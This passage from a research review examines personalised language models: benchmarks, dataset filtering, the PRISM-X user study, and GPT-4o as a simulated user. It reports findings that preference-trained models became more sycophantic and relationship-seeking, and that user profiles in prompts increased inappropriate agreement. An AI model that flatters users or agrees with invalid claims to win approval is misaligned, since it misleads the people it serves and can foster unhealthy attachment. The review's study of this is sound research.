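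However, the models in the main test received no information about the user, so Gemini's 76% shows how often a user's criteria coincide with what makes an answer good for most people, such as clear structure and practical advice, rather than how well Gemini personalises. Similarly, the eight-billion-parameter evaluator in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), trained on general rankings of answers with no user data, scored 73.3%. Even a simple classifier that saw only one aspect of style, how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of", was right up to 65% of the time.

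When Ma and colleagues did supply the user's history, by adding the earlier questions to the prompt, the reward models became less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. Today's reward models can therefore apply a user's criteria well but are poor at inferring them from raw history.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on the Arena part of PersonalRewardBench and tested them on their own questions, again without user profiles. On lifestyle questions, VPL scored 67% and an ordinary reward model scored 58% with an eight-billion-parameter base model. With a three-billion-parameter base, the ordinary model did better, scoring 71% to VPL's 57%. If changing the size of the base model can reverse the order of two methods, a ranking from one study is weak evidence for the ranking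 in another.

P-GenRM carries over to new users to some extent. After training on PersonalRewardBench, it ranked six language models by their answers to LaMP-QA questions. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with a reference ranking across three subject areas, compared with 0.62 for a much larger model without this training. With only six models to rank, swapping two adjacent models changes a correlation by 0.057, so the difference between the two averages is equivalent to one swap in one subject area.

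A developer also needs a reward model to pick the best of many answers, which is harder than choosing between two that differ by design. In *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark of diverse preferences, the best reward models got 73% of pairs right in ordinary chat but found the best of several answers only 56% of the time. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had general reward models pick from 64 candidates on nine datasets, and scored the picks by word overlap with a reference text. The best model achieved 2% to 23% of the possible improvement on six datasets and none on the other three.

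### What filtering does to a score

Researchers filter out pairs on which everyone agrees because those pairs can't show whether a method personalises. But a score on filtered data applies only to the pairs that remain. Poddar and colleagues kept about 4,000 of UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs for their two-user dataset, and VPL beat an ordinary reward model on them by 25 points. If the two models did equally well on the other pairs, VPL's advantage across all 64,000 would be about 1.6 points.

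Filtering one dataset in different ways can also produce different tests. The table shows three studies' results on versions of UltraFeedback-P with the same two types of user. The last row comes from *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Ordinary reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Kim and Kim | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 49.9% | 50.2% |

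Kim and Kim's version kept many pairs on which the two types agree, so an ordinary model does better on it. Wang and colleagues' ordinary model performs at chance, as in the original study, but VPL no longer helps. Wang and colleagues used much smaller language models, and VPL may also have lost the advantage of being given users' choices on a fixed pool of questions.

The same thing happened with PersonalLLM. GPO scored 81% and VPL 74% in Dong and colleagues' tests, but both scored about 50% in Wang and colleagues' tests. An ordinary reward model also fell from 74% to about 50%. The newer version of the dataset, which Wang and colleagues used, therefore presumably consists mostly of pairs of responses on which its users are evenly split.

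Wang and colleagues' method, P-TTT, adjusts a few of the reward model's weights with each of the user's past choices. It scored highest in their comparison, with about 75% on the two-user set, 64% on the four-user set and 62% on PersonalLLM. In a check that doesn't depend on the filter, they reversed the user's past choices to describe someone with the opposite tastes, then counted how many of the correct predictions stayed the same. For models that read those choices in the prompt, 86% did, compared with 22% for P-TTT.

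Adding past choices to the prompt raised accuracy on the training data from about 50% to more than 97%, but accuracy on new data was only 52–53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were using shortcuts, such as recognising users by the questions they had asked.

Some filters remove weak preferences instead of agreement. *PEARL* (2026) keeps a set of PRISM answers only if the set has four answers and the participant's highest and lowest ratings differ by more than 30 points out of 100, which leaves 18.5% of the data. The results held up with looser limits on the ratings, but a high score on such data is still weak evidence of how a method does on the many choices where people have only a slight preference.

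### Opposed users who never waver

A dataset makes personalisation look easier than it is if its users have opposite and perfectly consistent preferences. Suppose one user always picks the longer answer and another always picks the shorter one. A single model trained on both users' choices gets 50% accuracy, while a method given one choice from each user can predict all the others and get 100%.

Now give the same method Ana and Ben, who each pick the kind of answer they favour 60% of the time. Even if the method knew their tastes exactly, it would be right only 60% of the time. As before, the majority of 19 choices points to the right taste 81% of the time, so the method's accuracy on new choices is

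0.81 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.4 = 0.56

The method hasn't changed, but its lead over the pooled model has shrunk from 50 points to 6.

Results on PRISM are closer to this second case. Separate reward models, which predicted 80% of choices on P-SOUPS, predicted between 50% and 59% of choices on PRISM in *EXACT* (2026), where participants had about 20 comparisons each. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) found that most personalised methods were only slightly better than an ordinary reward model on both PRISM and Reddit TL;DR.

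## Do real people prefer a model fitted to them?

These PRISM results show how well models predict people's choices between existing answers. A model that predicts people's past choices poorly could still write answers they like. To test this, researchers have to fit a model to real people and then let the same people use it.

Kirk and colleagues tested this in PRISM-X. They trained models on the ratings PRISM's participants had given in late 2023, and in September 2025 they brought back 530 of those participants, born in 52 countries. Each participant held conversations in four categories: anything at all, something important to them, something controversial, and emotional wellbeing. The first three came from PRISM, and the last was new.

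In each category, the participant typed one prompt, saw replies from four unnamed models side by side in random positions, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

### The four models

All four are versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, mostly the small one with eight billion parameters.

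- The generic model is Llama as Meta released it.
- The pooled model had further training on everyone's PRISM choices, by direct preference optimization (DPO), without knowing who made which choice.
- The personalised model trained on the same choices but also learned a user vector for each participant.
- The prompted model had no further training but received a description of the participant in its prompt. For some participants this gave only demographic facts. For others it added their own statement of how a model should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM conversations. Some participants got a version with 70 billion parameters.

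The personalised model uses P-DPO, a method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). Let g(y, u) be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer y when the model receives user u's vector. For each comparison, P-DPO minimises

−α log σ(β[g(chosen, u) − g(rejected, u)]) − (1 − α) log σ(β[g(chosen, u₀) − g(rejected, u₀)])

The first term uses the vector of the person who chose, and the second uses a generic vector, u₀, shared by everyone. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Kirk and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5.

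Suppose Ana picks the longer of two answers and Ben picks the shorter. In the first term, the model can fit both choices by learning a different vector for each person. In the second term, their choices cancel out, as in pooled training. A new user with no history gets u₀.

The model has ten weights for each participant and uses them to blend ten shared components, much as reward factorisation blends base rewards. It puts the result in front of the prompt as ten artificial tokens. The descriptions given to the prompted model took up 17 to 58 times as many tokens.

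### What people chose

| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic | Ranked above generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 59% |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 58% |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 43% |

People clearly preferred both trained models to the generic one, including on emotional wellbeing, which the training data hadn't covered. But they showed little preference between the personalised model and the pooled one. The personalised model came higher in only 51% of the final rankings (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%). The difference in ratings was small, about 1.5 points out of 100, but statistically significant.

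Even the 1.5-point gap may be too high. Technical errors interrupted about 7% of the conversations and affected the pooled model most, and a model that failed on its first reply lost about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for the errors statistically, but when they left out the affected conversations instead, the gap was 0.9 points. It was 0.7 without the affected trials and 0.4 without any participant who had seen an error. Depending on the method, fitting to the individual therefore accounts for 7% to 25% of the personalised model's lead over the generic one.

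Participants also rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. The pooled model, which had no information about the participant, scored 5.5 points higher than the generic one. The prompted model, which had a description of the participant, scored 3.9 points lower. People seem to feel an answer is personalised when they like it, so a user's impression that an assistant understands them is poor evidence that it has learned their tastes.

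### Longer answers again

Much of the trained models' advantage comes from their longer answers. Their first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. With each additional 100 characters, the odds that a participant would choose an answer rose by 57%.

The next table shows the odds of choosing each model's first answer relative to the generic model's, where 1 means no difference.

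| Model | Odds | Odds with length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With length held constant, the pooled model's advantage and the prompted model's disadvantage almost disappear. The personalised model keeps a small advantage (1.14), which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that fitting to individuals does more than lengthen answers. The evidence for this is thin, because the confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.29 and the two trained models have the same adjusted odds, 1.19, in the final rankings. The adjustment to the final rankings may remove too much, however, because people who like a model may talk to it more and so receive more text.

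The prompted model's poor results are only weak evidence against personalising through prompts, the method commercial assistants use. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. Size alone didn't help, though, as participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version six points lower than the smaller one.

### Training on approval makes models more agreeable

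Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on how specific their answers were.

People gave higher ratings when any of the three traits was stronger, even with length held constant. One extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, one of sycophancy with 2.3, and one of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these by how much each trait increased gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, but they suggest that sycophancy made the trained models more appealing by about as much as fitting to the individual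 did.

Kirk and colleagues explain this by saying that preference data contains whatever people approve of in the moment, and training amplifies it. Their experiment doesn't measure the effects of using such a model for months, but they cite evidence that sycophancy makes people less considerate of others and that relationship-seeking can foster emotional attachment.

Agreement is sometimes appropriate, however, since a user who says something true should usually be told so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore judged agreement by whether the user's claim deserved it. In the three preference datasets studied, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. This margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

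There were exceptions. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether a model learns flattery from preference data depends on which data the developer uses. PRISM wasn't among the three datasets, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on them. Their results therefore qualify the explanation for PRISM-X but don't contradict the rise that Kirk and colleagues measured.

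Personalising through the prompt can also make a model too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to endorse a simulated user's claim. Putting a paragraph about that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about someone else made little difference, so the increase depended on the paragraph being about the user.

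*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in every model, and argues that personalisation should do more than mirror the user's views. In PRISM-X, by contrast, the prompted model was the least sycophantic of the four. The results may differ because PRISM-X users chose their own topics, while the 3,298 messages were written to elicit bad answers.

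### What people say they want, and what they do

Two years passed between the training data and the test, so participants' tastes may have changed. The share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32% in that time. But when participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how a model should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Fewer than half edited it, and most of the edits were small. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for guidance tailored to the individual, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

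This is only weak evidence that the tastes behind their choices stayed the same. People can easily agree with their own words when they see them on the screen, and in the original PRISM study, people's stated preferences were only loosely related to their reasons for liking particular answers.

People's behaviour in PRISM-X was also a poor guide to which model they said they liked best. Their ratings and the prices they offered identified the same favourite 72% of the time. But the model they wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four models at random. Someone may write more to a model because it hasn't yet answered what they meant to ask. A system trained on these behavioural signals would often learn to imitate a model other than the user's favourite.

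At the end, participants rated six ways of personalising a model on how useful each would be, how much control it would leave them, and how comfortable they would feel with it. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| What the model would learn from | Acceptability, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
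| Demographic facts | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

People preferred active methods, in which they tell the system what they like, to passive methods, in which the system infers it. Chat history, which assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already use, scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. Ratings may have scored high partly because participants had just spent most of an hour rating answers.

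### The same experiment with simulated users

Most of the methods above have been tested mainly on simulated users, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic profile, their description of their values and their statement of how a model should behave. In one version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

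| Who ranked the models | Matched the participant's favourite | Average agreement with the participant's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant, judging by their ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The last column runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, with 0 expected by chance. The last row compares each participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same trial, which shows how consistent their own judgments are.

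Simulated users that held their own conversations were barely useful for predicting which model each participant would like best. The personalised model was the favourite about a third of the time, so always guessing it would have been as accurate.

Across all participants, both versions of the simulation reproduced the large differences between models almost perfectly. But the version given the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing the comparison that matters most here. A developer could have used these simulations to choose preference training over prompting, but not to decide whether to add user vectors.

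Some of the errors came from the order in which the models were listed. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it preferred the model listed first 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. People preferred the first 24% of the time and the last 29% of the time.

The simulated users also talked differently. They flattered the models, recited their own profiles and favoured safe policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel–Palestine or recent news. This changed how the models behaved. A model tended to become more sycophantic when a real user did, but slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A developer who tests only with simulated users could therefore miss how flattery builds up in real conversations.

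These results apply to GPT-4o with a written persona, a common but fairly simple way to simulate people. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators, some trained on real behaviour, may do better.

### Larger gains against weaker rivals

Two smaller studies seem to contradict PRISM-X. Shenfeld and colleagues' 28 volunteers chose personalised answers over GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time. In Singh and colleagues' study, 50 people from several continents labelled some pairs of answers, then compared personalised and ordinary answers to 11 new questions. They preferred answers from FSPO, the team's method, 68% of the time over those of the model it started from, and 72% of the time over those of a model that had learned to imitate the dataset's varied answers.

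Neither study asked people to compare the personalised model with one trained on everyone's preferences, the comparison that showed a small gain in PRISM-X. Singh and colleagues tested such a pooled model only with simulated users. It beat the original model 72% of the time, and FSPO beat the original 83% of the time. Pooled training therefore accounted for about two-thirds of FSPO's gain over an even split, even though the researchers had deliberately given these users different tastes. The human win rates may likewise come largely from improvements everyone would like.

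The studies also covered different topics. Singh and colleagues used everyday requests for advice, where a recommendation can suit one person and not another. Two of PRISM-X's four categories were about values or controversy, where many people may want much the same thing, such as a calm and informative answer.

Another way to isolate the personal part is to give a model the wrong person's profile. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tried this on writing tasks, replacing each user's profile with one from another user with similar content. An index of output quality fell only from 100 to 99.1, while the profile's benefit in predicting the user's own text fell by about two-fifths. Most of what made the profiles useful was evidently not specific to the user.

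In the largest recent study, *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. The model had either no information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations, or a summary of a survey they had filled in. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how useful, competent and close the model seemed, but personalisation did affect people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

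This supports PRISM-X's finding only indirectly, because the models had facts about people's lives but had not learned from their choices between answers. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for about 1,140 participants, enough to detect a fairly small effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

### Similar tastes or a blunt instrument?

The gain in PRISM-X may have been small because individual tastes matter little. Kirk and colleagues had thought that training a model on people who want contradictory things might make it worse for each of them, but the pooled model improved on the generic one for participants as a whole. Most people seem to like specific, friendly and somewhat longer answers.

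Noise in people's judgments doesn't explain the result away. The agreement of 0.57 between participants' ratings and rankings means that the two put a given pair of models in the same order about 79% of the time. If each has the same probability r of showing the person's true preference, then

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.785

which makes r about 88%. An observed win rate of 51% then corresponds to a true rate of about 51.3%. People asked again on another day would be less consistent, but even with r at 70% the true rate would be only 52.5%.

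The other reading is that people's tastes do differ, but this data and this model couldn't capture them. PRISM has too few choices per person to reveal a moderate taste. The model was small, was trained on the data for a single pass, and described each person with ten weights.

The 50-word limit on PRISM's answers is a more basic problem because it hides differences in the length people want. Training could teach the model to write a little more for everyone, but not how much more each person would like. Kirk and colleagues also told all four models in PRISM-X to keep to around 50 words. Tables, which Arena's voters disagree about sharply, hardly fit into 50 words. The word limit may partly explain why Fradkin and colleagues predicted a larger gain from knowing the individual.

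The pooled model may also have been partly personalised. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who like different things often ask about different things. If participants returned with the same interests and ways of writing, a model trained on their earlier prompts could have inferred the kind of person asking without a name or a vector. The 1.5 points would then measure only what the vector added to the information in the prompt.

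The second reading fits the benchmark results better. Several methods that work differently from P-DPO also barely beat pooled training on PRISM, which suggests that the data limits the gain from personalization. But this doesn't show that longer answers and more choices per person would produce a large gain. PRISM-X shows only that, for short answers, a developer with this much data gets most of the benefit by training on a varied group of people, and should expect the model to become more flattering whether or not it is fitted to individuals.
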